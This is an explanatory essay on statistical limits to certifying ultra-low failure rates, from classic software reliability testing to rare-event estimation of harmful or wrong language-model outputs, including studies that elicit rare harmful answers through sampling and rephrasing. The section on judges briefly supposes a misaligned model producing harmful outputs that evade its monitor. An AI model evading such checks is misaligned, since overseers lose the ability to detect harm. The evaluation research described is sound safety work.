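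Waiting for a single failure of the finished program would take 1.14 million years, so the growth model cuts the wait to about a third. It can't do much better, because the last bug developers have to find causes failures at a rate nearly as low as the one they want to demonstrate. The extrapolation is also optimistic, because it assumes that each bug removal cuts the failure rate fourfold, while the last three recorded for A1 each cut it by less than half.

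Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failure, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and there is no limit to how bad that bug might be.

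Butler and Finelli also reject multiplying the failure rates of independently written versions, because nobody can show in a feasible amount of time that the versions fail independently.

### Systems that act rarely and run fast

Their argument has an exception. If a mission contains N inputs, the tolerable failure rate per input is the mission's tolerable failure probability P divided by N. The expected number of tests before such a failure appears is N/P, and if each test takes R seconds,

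expected test time ≈ R × N/P

So a system that handles few inputs in service, and that testers can run quickly, needs far less testing. Butler and Finelli calculate the time for P = 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission and a tenth of a second per test:

| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
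| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They are not very hopeful about it. Testers can't choose how often a system receives inputs, slower systems usually do more computing per input, and checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it. These objections concern flight computers and similar real-time systems. For other software, Ashmore (2014) replies in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that testers can sometimes get useful numbers.

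Ashmore points out that 4.61 million tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence, and that embedded programs are often small enough to run millions of tests easily. A few can even be tested on every possible input. Ashmore's test environment ran 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could try every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags (about 134 million) in under four hours. If a monitoring program has to act on only a few million distinct inputs, testers can try only those, though they still need to consider false alarms on the others.

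A rough estimate of a failure rate can be enough to change a design decision. In Ashmore's example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and a third part can cause a failure by itself. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part 10⁻⁵. If analysts give the program an implausible 10⁻³¹, as some do, the third part looks like the weak point. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the pair fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the third part's rate, and the effort should go into the pair. Ashmore does not claim that every program allows such estimates, and thinks millions of hours of testing for continuously running software "is stretching the bounds of plausibility".

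An AI model that makes rare, high-stakes decisions seems to fit the exception. Suppose a model decides once a day whether to shut down a chemical plant, and the owner tolerates one dangerous error in 1,000 years. That is one error in 365,000 decisions, so the rule of three requires about 1.1 million test cases with no dangerous errors. If each case takes a minute and 100 run in parallel, the test takes about a week. Random sampling makes this possible without testing every input, which would be infeasible because a 100-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions.

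Finding 1.1 million realistic cases is the harder task. The plant has perhaps a few dozen recorded emergencies, so engineers would have to generate the rest, and the bound would then hold only for the kinds of cases they generate. Suppose one real situation in 10,000 is a kind the generator never produces, and the model gets all of those wrong. Its true failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁴, nearly 40 times the target, and no number of generated tests would reveal these failures.

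The judge's accuracy matters too, though people can recheck its false alarms by hand. If it detects only half of the dangerous errors of every type, testers can compensate by running twice as many cases. A type of error that it never detects is a serious problem, because a clean run then puts no bound on how often that error occurs.

The exception therefore solves only the problem of how much computing the tests need. The realism of the cases and the quality of the judge remain obstacles. The exception also applies only to systems that can do harm at a few known moments. An agent that could do something irreversible in any of a billion routine actions a year is closer to the flight computer.

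### Even odds

A confidence bound gives a limit on the failure rate, but the owner of a system usually wants to know the chance that it will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this chance with Bayesian statistics. An assessor starts with a probability distribution over the unknown failure rate (the prior) and updates it on the evidence to get the posterior.

Let the system fail at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so the chance of surviving x hours is e^(−λx). An assessor with no idea about λ might treat every value as equally plausible. After x hours without failure, values of λ that made the clean run unlikely lose weight, and the posterior density becomes x × e^(−λx). To find the chance of surviving a further t hours, average e^(−λt) over that distribution:

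∫ e^(−λt) × x e^(−λx) dλ = x/(x + t)

Setting t = x gives one half, so after x failure-free hours the assessor has even odds of another x. For even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours, the system must first run for 10⁹ hours without failing. Better odds require longer testing. A fleet that will fly 10⁸ hours in its lifetime, and whose owner wants a 90% chance of no failure, would need 9 × 10⁸ failure-free hours beforehand, nine times its service life.

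Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is unrealistic, since few engineers think a failure rate of a thousand per hour is as plausible as one near zero. Another standard "ignorant" prior, with weight proportional to 1/λ, gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that priors meant to express no information can lead to conflicting conclusions when an event has never happened. It recommends that analysts put what they know into the prior and work with the full posterior, because a cautious upper bound can mislead later decisions.

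A more informative prior has to be very strong to help much, though. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an assessor would need to believe beforehand in order to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. In the most favourable of their examples, the assessor must already give it a 46% chance, so the test adds only four percentage points.

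Twenty years after writing that paper, Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They hold that the basic message still stands, while some requirements have become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per demand, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the whole protection system at Sizewell B. The software-based part of Sizewell B's system, with its target of 10⁻³, is only one layer. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and the judge of the results.

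Other writers often credit them with a fixed limit on the failure rate anyone can demonstrate, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They never proposed one, and call it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. The rate an assessor can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. If they rewrote the paper, they would give more space to confidence in claims. They point out, for example, that good development practice is evidence that a program might contain no faults, which is a different claim from a low failure rate.

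### How much prior evidence can save

Few assessors can honestly write down a complete prior. They may only be able to say, for example, "I'm 90% sure that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴." Conservative Bayesian inference works with such partial statements. It considers every prior consistent with the statement and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after testing (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). The assessor can then defend the result to anyone who accepts the statement.

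A simple case shows how much this can save. An assessor is sure with probability θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and wants confidence that it is at most some larger value b. The worst prior puts the probability θ exactly at ε, where clean runs are least likely among the good values, and the rest just above b, where they are most likely among the bad ones. Working through the update, the number of clean tests needed is about

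ln(final odds / starting odds) / (b − ε)

The starting odds are θ/(1 − θ). With θ = 90%, ε = 10⁻⁴, b = 10⁻³ and a final confidence of 99%, the odds must rise from 9 to 99. That takes about 2,700 clean tests, compared with 4,603 for an assessor who uses no prior evidence. An assessor who is only 50% sure at the start needs about 5,100, so the prior evidence saves no tests.

In this formula the starting belief is inside a logarithm and the target is in the denominator, so prior evidence can usefully reduce the number of tests, but a target a thousand times stricter still needs about a thousand times as many. For the 10⁻¹¹ example, an assessor who is already 90% sure of 10⁻¹² still needs about 2.7 × 10¹¹ clean actions to reach 99% confidence.

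Reaching 90% confidence isn't easy either. Assessors commonly draw confidence from a developer's record with similar products. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, model an assessor who has seen three earlier products each handle 10⁷ demands without failing. For most of the priors they tried, this gives a new product of the same family only about a 75% chance of doing the same. If the new product has itself handled 10⁷ demands without failing, its chance of handling another 10⁷ is more than 90% in every case they tried. In one example, the two kinds of evidence together lowered the chance of a failure in the next 10⁷ demands from 4% to 1%.

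That fourfold gain may be worth having, since using the earlier record takes the developer almost no extra work. But the calculation assumes that the products are similar in the relevant way. Each generation of a company's language models has new abilities and people use it for new tasks, so the developer would need to argue separately that successive models are similar in this way, even if they look like a family.

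### Tests that are not independent

Every bound so far assumes that the tests are independent. A benchmark might have 10,000 questions made from 100 templates by changing names and numbers. If a model passes either every question from a template or none of them, a perfect score amounts to 100 independent successes, and the bound is 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000.

Salako and Zhao study a model in which one test's result can depend on the previous one. In the most extreme form, every test has the same result as the first. A system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 then passes every test with probability 99.99%, whether there are ten tests or ten billion, so tests after the first add no evidence.

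Dependence between tests can matter even to an assessor who doesn't believe it is so extreme. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who sees a 5% chance that tests are positively correlated, and calculate the lowest confidence in the target consistent with that view. As clean results accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean record is somewhat surprising even for a good system, and at some point a better explanation is that the test cases are all alike and easy, or that the judge is broken. The effect disappears if the assessor can rule out those explanations.

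How seriously to take the fall depends on the worst-case assumption and the form of the prior. Salako and Zhao's assessor gives no weight to the possibility that the software has no faults. In their preliminary results, allowing for that possibility brings the cautious answer much closer to the ordinary one. This may help when assessing a small shutdown program, but it seems hard to justify for a large language model.

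### Systems that change

A bound also applies only to the version of the system that was tested and the environment it was tested in. Daniels and Tudor insist that the count of failure-free hours must restart after a software change unless the developer can show that the old evidence is still valid. The environment can also change. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016, completes 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

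Restarting the count after a fix can be too lenient. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a reactor protection system that had to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence, which takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. If the system fails on the 1,000th demand and the developer repairs the fault, Littlewood and Wright calculate that it should then handle 5,635 further demands without failing, because an early failure is evidence that the software is poor in general. If the failure had come on the last demand of the original test, 2,033 more would be enough. Unlimited retries are worse, because a system whose true failure probability is exactly 10⁻³ passes about one attempt in 100 by luck, even if nobody fixes anything.

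These rules count the demands before the repair as evidence about the repaired program, and they ignore the possibility that the repair introduced a worse fault. This simplification is defensible when the repair changes only a few lines of code. But retraining a neural network can change its behaviour on any input, so the record from before retraining is much weaker evidence about the new model.

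Suppose a developer replaces its model every three months and customers use it for 10⁹ actions a year. Each version then takes about 2.5 × 10⁸ actions before it is retired. Even if a version never caused a catastrophe, its full record would bound its catastrophe rate only at about 10⁻⁸ per action, roughly a thousand times the tolerable rate of 10⁻¹¹. The developer would not have that bound until the version was retired.

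## Estimating the probability of rare failures

When failures are rare, a tester who draws cases at random spends nearly all the effort on cases where nothing goes wrong. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ to within about 10% takes ten million runs of the model. Physicists and chemists have long studied events too rare to wait for by sampling where the events are common and then correcting the estimate for the biased sampling. Since 2025, several research groups have adapted these methods to language models.

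Some groups study rare inputs, such as a maths question that a model gets wrong only when it contains a particular number. Others study rare outputs to one input, such as a harmful answer to a request that the model almost always refuses. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a specified unwanted behaviour. In both cases the testers must first decide which failures to count, and a method that finds rare failures does not necessarily find severe ones.

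### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that a model gives output x to some query, and let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts x as a failure and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is

μ = Σ p(x) × h(x)

Now take a second distribution q, called the proposal, which produces failures more often. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

So a tester can draw k outputs from q instead of p, give each the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and average:

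estimate = (1/k) × Σ w(xᵢ) × h(xᵢ)

A failure that the proposal distribution makes a thousand times more common gets a thousandth of the weight, so the expected value of the estimate is exactly μ.

As an invented example, suppose a model can respond to a query in three ways, two of them harmful:

| Output | Original probability p | Proposal probability q | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9998 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
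| Harmful answer A | 0.00015 | 0.3 | 0.0005 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.00025 |

The true elicitation probability is 0.0002. A tester who draws 1,000 outputs from the original model has an 82% chance of seeing no harmful answer at all. From the proposal, the tester gets about 500 refusals, 300 of A and 200 of B, and the estimate is

(300 × 0.0005 + 200 × 0.00025)/1,000 = 0.0002

Its standard error is about 3.4% of the true value. Direct sampling would need 4.2 million outputs to do as well.

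The ideal proposal, q(x) = p(x) × h(x)/μ, produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. In this example, it produces A three times in four and B once in four. Every output then has a weight of exactly 0.0002, so a single draw gives μ. But building this proposal requires already knowing μ and every output that fails, so practical methods look for one close to it.

The proposal must also be able to produce every failure that the original model can produce, a condition known as shared support. Suppose the proposal refuses half the time, gives answer A the other half, and never gives answer B. The estimate then settles at 0.00015, a quarter too low, but its standard error is only 3% and nothing in the sample would reveal the mistake.

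A proposal can meet the condition and still give a misleading estimate if it very rarely produces B. If it produces B once in 100,000 draws, B has a weight of 5. About 99% of runs of 1,000 draws contain no B, and their estimates are close to 0.00015. In the other 1%, the estimate is about 0.005, which is 25 times too high. The average over all runs is correct, but the tester usually has only one run.

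### Rare answers to harmful requests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why a single answer per query is a poor test. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreaks, and put them to five open models that developers had trained to refuse. They compared one answer, made from the likeliest word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers. The figures are the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

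| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look the same on one answer, and Llama is worse on 10,000.

False alarms by the judge, a model trained to grade answers, could account for part of the rise. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of the requests. Olmo's result gives some idea of how large the problem could be. Even if every harmful answer attributed to Olmo were a false alarm, the judge's error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000, and the same rate would explain at most about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. (The judge might be less accurate on Llama's answers, of course.)

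To estimate the elicitation probability of each request, Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily. They blend in the original model so that no output becomes impossible, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the version closest to the ideal sampling distribution. Estimates from 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. They report estimating probabilities near 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples, and matching direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In a separate test of flattery and invented facts, the reduction in samples was larger for rarer behaviour.

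The evidence at 10⁻⁴ is weaker than it sounds, because the reference figure there is a single harmful answer in 10,000, which is compatible (at 95% confidence) with any probability between about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. Angell and colleagues also left out of the comparison every request for which direct sampling had found nothing, which was 82% of the requests for Olmo. If a request's true probability is 10⁻⁵, direct sampling either finds nothing, and the request is excluded, or finds at least one harmful answer and overstates the probability at least tenfold. The comparison therefore can't test the method well at the low end. Some of the estimates are far lower, including 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, and direct sampling could not check them.

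Small changes in wording mattered more than the choice of sampling method. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ as originally phrased and 0.19 in the worst rephrasing. The largest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but direct sampling confirmed that the worst rephrasings quickly drew harmful answers. If users were equally likely to use each of the 25 versions, the average probability would be at least 0.19/25, or 0.0076. That is about 8,000 times the figure for the original wording, so a precise estimate for one phrasing may be almost useless as an estimate for the topic.

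### Rare questions that a model gets wrong

Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to inputs. They took nine templates for school maths problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They counted a question as failed if the majority of several answers was wrong, because voting removes one-off errors.

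The remaining failures were concentrated on particular input values. In a template about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from questions in which 2/7 of the balls were blue. The template allows 31 fractions, so the model failed on these questions about 25 times as often as on the average question. In another template, 86% of Qwen's failures came from recipes with one cup of water, because the model kept making a needless unit conversion. In a template about fruit harvests, 81% of Gemini's failures came from questions with a field of 35 units.

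The cross-entropy method uses this pattern to build a proposal automatically:

1. Start by choosing each name and number uniformly at random.
2. Draw a batch of questions, run the model and keep the ones it fails.
3. Weight each failure by p/q, and count how often each name and number appears among the weighted failures.
4. Move the sampling probabilities part of the way towards those counts.
5. Repeat, ten times in this case, then mix in some of the original uniform distribution and estimate the failure rate by importance sampling.

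The final mixing limits the weights. If a share λ of the proposal q is the original distribution p, then q is at least λ × p everywhere, so no weight p/q can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the limit is 10.

The best result was a 156-fold reduction in the number of runs needed for a given precision, for Gemini on the harvest template with votes over 16 answers. With votes over four answers, the same model on the same template gained only 6%. Among the 17 combinations of model and template with enough failures to measure, using the largest number of votes and λ = 0.1, the median reduction was about 4.6-fold and the second best was 17-fold.

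The estimates separated models that look alike on a leaderboard. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but their failure rates were 0.0614% for Qwen, 0.0328% for Gemini and 0.0254% for gpt-oss-20b. Qwen failed 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b, which amounts to about 360 more wrong answers per million such questions.

Kim and colleagues could not measure nine of the 27 combinations, because the models never failed within the testing budget. For gpt-oss-20b these were templates 1 (fog crossing a city), 3 (students' hobbies), 5 (sugar in drinks) and 6 (fruit harvests). For Gemini they were templates 1, 3, 5, 7 (juggling) and 8 (placing objects on trays). Qwen also stopped failing on template 8 once it had eight or more votes.

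For the combinations without failures, the only reported result is that the rate lies between zero and 5.3 × 10⁻⁶. The upper bound comes from a million draws, but the draws reuse a store of about 100,000 questions with 16 to 40 saved answers each. They are less informative than a million new tests, so a correct upper bound would probably be higher.

Despite its title, the paper reports no non-zero failure rate below 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, well above the 10⁻⁵ that five nines allows. Any combination that does reach five nines is presumably among those with no observed failures, which the method needs in order to adapt its sampling distribution. If a model fails once in ten million questions, ten batches of 100,000 have a 90% chance of containing no failure, in which case the distribution never changes.

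### Reaching a rare event in stages

Multilevel splitting can begin without a single failure, provided that the tester can measure how close each case comes to failing. It writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Let s be a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure, and let τ be the score at which it fails. Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₘ = τ. Then

P(s ≥ τ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ τ given s ≥ Lₘ₋₁)

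A typical version works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the original distribution and score them.
2. Keep the top 100 and set the first level at the lowest score among them.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again. Alter each copy in small random steps, cancelling any step that drops below the level. (The rule for accepting steps must preserve the original distribution above the level.)
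4. Score the new set, raise the level to keep the top tenth again, and repeat until the level reaches τ.

Each round contributes a factor of 0.1, so nine rounds reach 10⁻⁹. If the altered copies were independent, nine rounds of 1,000 samples would give an estimate with a relative error of about 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion draws to match that. In practice the copies resemble the originals, so the error is larger, and the small steps require more computation.

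Webb and colleagues brought the method to neural networks in 2019 to estimate how often image classifiers would violate a safety threshold. The score has a natural meaning for a classifier, which gives every possible label a number, so the tester can measure how close a wrong label is to overtaking the right one. A score is harder to define for text, because an answer can go from harmless to harmful in one word and there is no obvious sense in which one refusal is closer to compliance than another.

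Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel and pause at set points to sort the unfinished ones into groups. They then copy answers in groups that have few and drop some from crowded groups, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. Every word still comes from the original model. The resulting estimate of a rare event's probability is unbiased however they form the groups, although bad groups make it very noisy.

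One test used a small model that writes children's stories and a prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With the best grouping, the average estimate over 40 runs was within 1% of the true rate, but estimates from individual runs varied by more than the rate itself, at (1.25 ± 2.07) × 10⁻⁵. The method was about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

Liu and colleagues also compared their method with a version of Angell's on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run and five runs. For requests about disinformation, harassment and illegal goods, where the true rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, Angell's method was off by 31%, 44% and 129%, and theirs by 14%, 16% and 26%. But they were testing a rival to their own method, and the details suggest that Angell's was not working as intended. On the first two kinds of request, its proposal produced harmful answers less often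 than the original model did. By a rough calculation, plain sampling with the same number of answers would have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%, so the test doesn't show that either method improves on plain sampling for a modern model at these rates.

Splitting works better for a harm that comes in degrees. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a tool that scores a response by its length or by how much it repeats itself. Both waste computing time, and both increase gradually, so the levels are easy to set. RareTrap needs only the model's responses. The team ran it on ten open models and, for overlong answers only, on two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could estimate a probability with as few as 200 responses, though that is probably too few to reach very rare events. With hypothetical settings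 of 100 responses per level and a tenth kept each time, 200 responses would reach events with a probability of about 10⁻².

### One in a billion on small models

Some research tries to estimate much lower probabilities, but for simpler models and events. In the standard problem, set by Wu and Hilton (2025), a model reads a random input from a known distribution and always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of one). The task is to estimate the probability that it picks one particular token, which stands in for a harmful behaviour, when that probability is too small to estimate by direct sampling.

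*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reviews Wu and Hilton's estimators and adds a new one, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The first kind of estimator uses importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger a given token. For the rarest tokens it often finds none, so its estimate is zero.

The second kind, quadratic logit decomposition, works with activations, the numbers the network computes just before it picks the token. It divides each activation into a part that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines the first part of every activation with the remainder of every other. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which trigger the token even though no real input did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently. In real networks they may not, and Parulekar and Liu found that the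 method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events.

Their own estimator applies multilevel splitting to activations, with a score that measures how close the target token is to becoming the most likely one. They fit a smooth, heavy-tailed distribution to the network's real activations, and the sampler moves up through the levels in small steps that keep the activations plausible under that distribution. This removes the independence assumption, but the estimate is only as good as the fitted distribution, and a probability of 10⁻⁹ depends on the part of it where there are hardly any data to fit.

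Parulekar and Liu also argue that earlier comparisons scored estimators badly. For a true probability q and an estimate p, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

A tenfold overestimate costs 1.4 on this scale and a tenfold underestimate 6.7, which suits a safety engineer who would rather be alarmed than surprised. But an estimate of zero has an infinite cost. Wu and Hilton handled this by fitting a correction to each method's estimates, and the correction uses the true probabilities, which a tester in practice doesn't have. Parulekar and Liu replace the loss with

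∫ (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt, taken from t = q to t = p

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss weights underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and α = 1.5 penalizes a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally.

The ranking of the estimators depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. The experiments used transformers (the type of network behind language models) with one, two and four layers, which is tiny by current standards. When both errors were penalized about equally, the splitting method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition could win because it tends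 to overestimate. That seems a reasonable hedge for catastrophic risks, but only if the method also overestimates on the next model, and nobody has shown that it must.

Other researchers have looked for rare outputs instead of rare inputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce a chosen event more often, with a penalty for differing too much from the original, and use the copy as the proposal distribution. Unlike Angell's method, the training can start without an example of the event, but it needs some measure of progress towards it.

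The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For events in which a specified token appears, with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the compute used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs, so an event with a true probability of 10⁻⁸ could be estimated at anywhere from 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Such estimates can distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-billion problem, but they aren't precise enough to certify either figure.

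Yang and colleagues chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, and they criticise other groups for weaker checks. They argue that Wu and Hilton based their reference values on too few hits, and that Angell's reference values depend on another model's judgments.

### Estimates far below what anyone can check

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, borrow more directly from statistical physics. They study how often a children's-story model with about eight million parameters writes text that is very hard to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Their sampler starts with one story, cuts it at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The acceptance rule favours stories with extreme scores, and they tighten it in ten steps. They then combine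 the samples from all the steps and reweight them to recover the original probabilities, which is a form of importance sampling.

According to a lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* on the conference website, eight million generated texts were enough to study events estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples. There is no way to confirm that probability. Dorman and colleagues also drew 4.2 million stories directly, which can check probabilities down to about one in a million. Below that, they had to compare the method's own results with one another. Doubling the length of the sampling runs changed some of the rarest estimates by nearly their full value, and they conclude that those estimates are likely to be of the right order of magnitude. Yang and colleagues report that when they tried the method on events with known probabilities, it found no instance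 of any event rarer than about 10⁻⁵. The method may have suited those events less well than a reading score that changes gradually.

The texts were as informative as the probabilities. Many of the stories with the highest reading scores repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in a character's name that begins "Trururu". The formula counted these strings as long words, so the stories scored high without containing difficult prose. A sampler that searches for extreme scores will find texts that are scored wrongly, and these can be more common than the failures the tester had in mind.

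### When the sampler finds nothing

The rule of three doesn't apply to a clean run from a proposal, because the proposal may be unable to find the failures. Mixing in the original distribution, as Kim and colleagues do, gives a small guarantee. If a share λ of the proposal is the original distribution, the proposal hits failures at least λ times as often as the original model does, so n draws without a failure imply

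failure rate ≤ 3/(λ × n)

With λ = 0.1 and 1,000 draws, the bound is 3%, compared with 0.3% from 1,000 plain draws. Importance sampling therefore works well for measuring failures it can find, but it is poor at showing that there are none, which is what matters for a catastrophic failure that nobody has yet seen.

Zeros turned up in almost every study, and researchers handled them differently. Kim and colleagues reported a range, Angell and colleagues dropped the requests whose reference value was zero, and Parulekar and Liu changed the scoring rule. Reporting the zero itself would be the most dangerous kind of underestimate.

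Confidence intervals don't always reveal that the proposal has missed a group of failures, because the miss also makes the interval too narrow. Kim and colleagues checked whether their 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99 times in 100, and calculated the savings only for settings that passed. They could check this because they had saved answers to every question and knew the true rate. In practice, a tester doesn't know the true rate and has to trust the interval.

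### What counts as a failure, and for whom

Reweighting can also magnify the judge's mistakes. In the three-output example, a refusal has a weight of 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of the 500 refusals in the sample, the estimate rises by 2/1,000, or 0.002, ten times the true probability. People can catch these false alarms by rereading the flagged outputs in order of weight. But rereading doesn't reveal harm the judge misses, and Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that evade the judge.

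The proposal is built for one definition of failure and can miss failures under other definitions. Liu and colleagues measured this effect on the children's-story model. They estimated the probability of a very toxic story, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the samples already drawn. At the lowest threshold, where the true probability was 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, two proposal-based methods, including Angell's, gave estimates about 60% too low. Liu and colleagues' own method, which samples only from the original model, was within 3% in most versions.

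A tester who knows about the wider definition can build a new proposal, so the result is more worrying for failures that nobody has thought to define. A proposal that makes an agent more likely to delete files may not make it more likely to email them to a stranger. Direct sampling would at least show a reviewer both kinds of failure at their natural rates.

Every estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs used to compute it. Kim and colleagues draw all allowed numbers with equal probability, which is not how people write maths problems. On the template about balls, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate would drop by about four-fifths if no problem used the fraction 2/7, and would be 25 times the average if every problem did.

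RareTrap's inputs are even further from real use. The program draws a random point, converts it into a string of tokens using the vocabulary of a second language model, and sends the string to the model under test. This lets the tester reproduce the distribution exactly and compare several models on it. Eshra and colleagues found that the probabilities varied a lot with the choice of second model. They call the probabilities "controlled reference measures" and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

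A tester could run the methods on a realistic sample of queries, if a developer had one. Each query would then have its own elicitation probability, and the tester would still have to extrapolate from the sample to the far larger number of queries that users will send.

### Which rates the experiments have confirmed

The lowest rates that researchers could compare with a reference value are very different on capable models and on toy ones:

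| Study | Models | What is rare | Lowest rate checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Kim and colleagues | Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Maths questions answered wrongly | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers | About 10⁻⁴ (one hit in 10,000) |
| Liu and colleagues | Story model, 33 million parameters | Toxic stories | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
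| Dorman and colleagues | Story model, 8 million parameters | Text with extreme scores | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Parulekar and Liu | Transformers with one to four layers | Inputs that trigger a chosen token | 10⁻⁹ |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Chosen tokens and scored text | 10⁻⁹ |

On models that people might use, the evidence covers failure rates only down to about 10⁻⁴, which direct sampling can measure without any special method. Generating ten thousand answers to one request takes little compute. The compute that special methods save matters when a tester has thousands of requests, or when each answer takes a lot of compute to generate.

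The experiments at 10⁻⁹ estimate the probability of events like a particular token appearing. A computer can detect these without error, and researchers can measure the true probability by running a small model billions of times. Neither is possible for a large model that might help someone make a weapon. Checking one estimate of 10⁻⁹ to within 30% would take about ten billion answers to a single query, and people would have to review every apparent success. Confidence in the estimate would therefore have to come from how accurate the method was on small models.

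Long outputs make the step from small to large models harder. The weight of an answer is the product of the weights of its tokens, so small differences accumulate, as Yang and colleagues point out. If each token of a harmful answer is 10% more likely under the original model than under the proposal, an answer of 100 tokens has a weight of about 14,000, and one of 500 tokens has a weight of about 5 × 10²⁰. Agents that work for hours produce far longer sequences. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend their formula to conversations by simulating the user's replies, but their experiments cover only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering.

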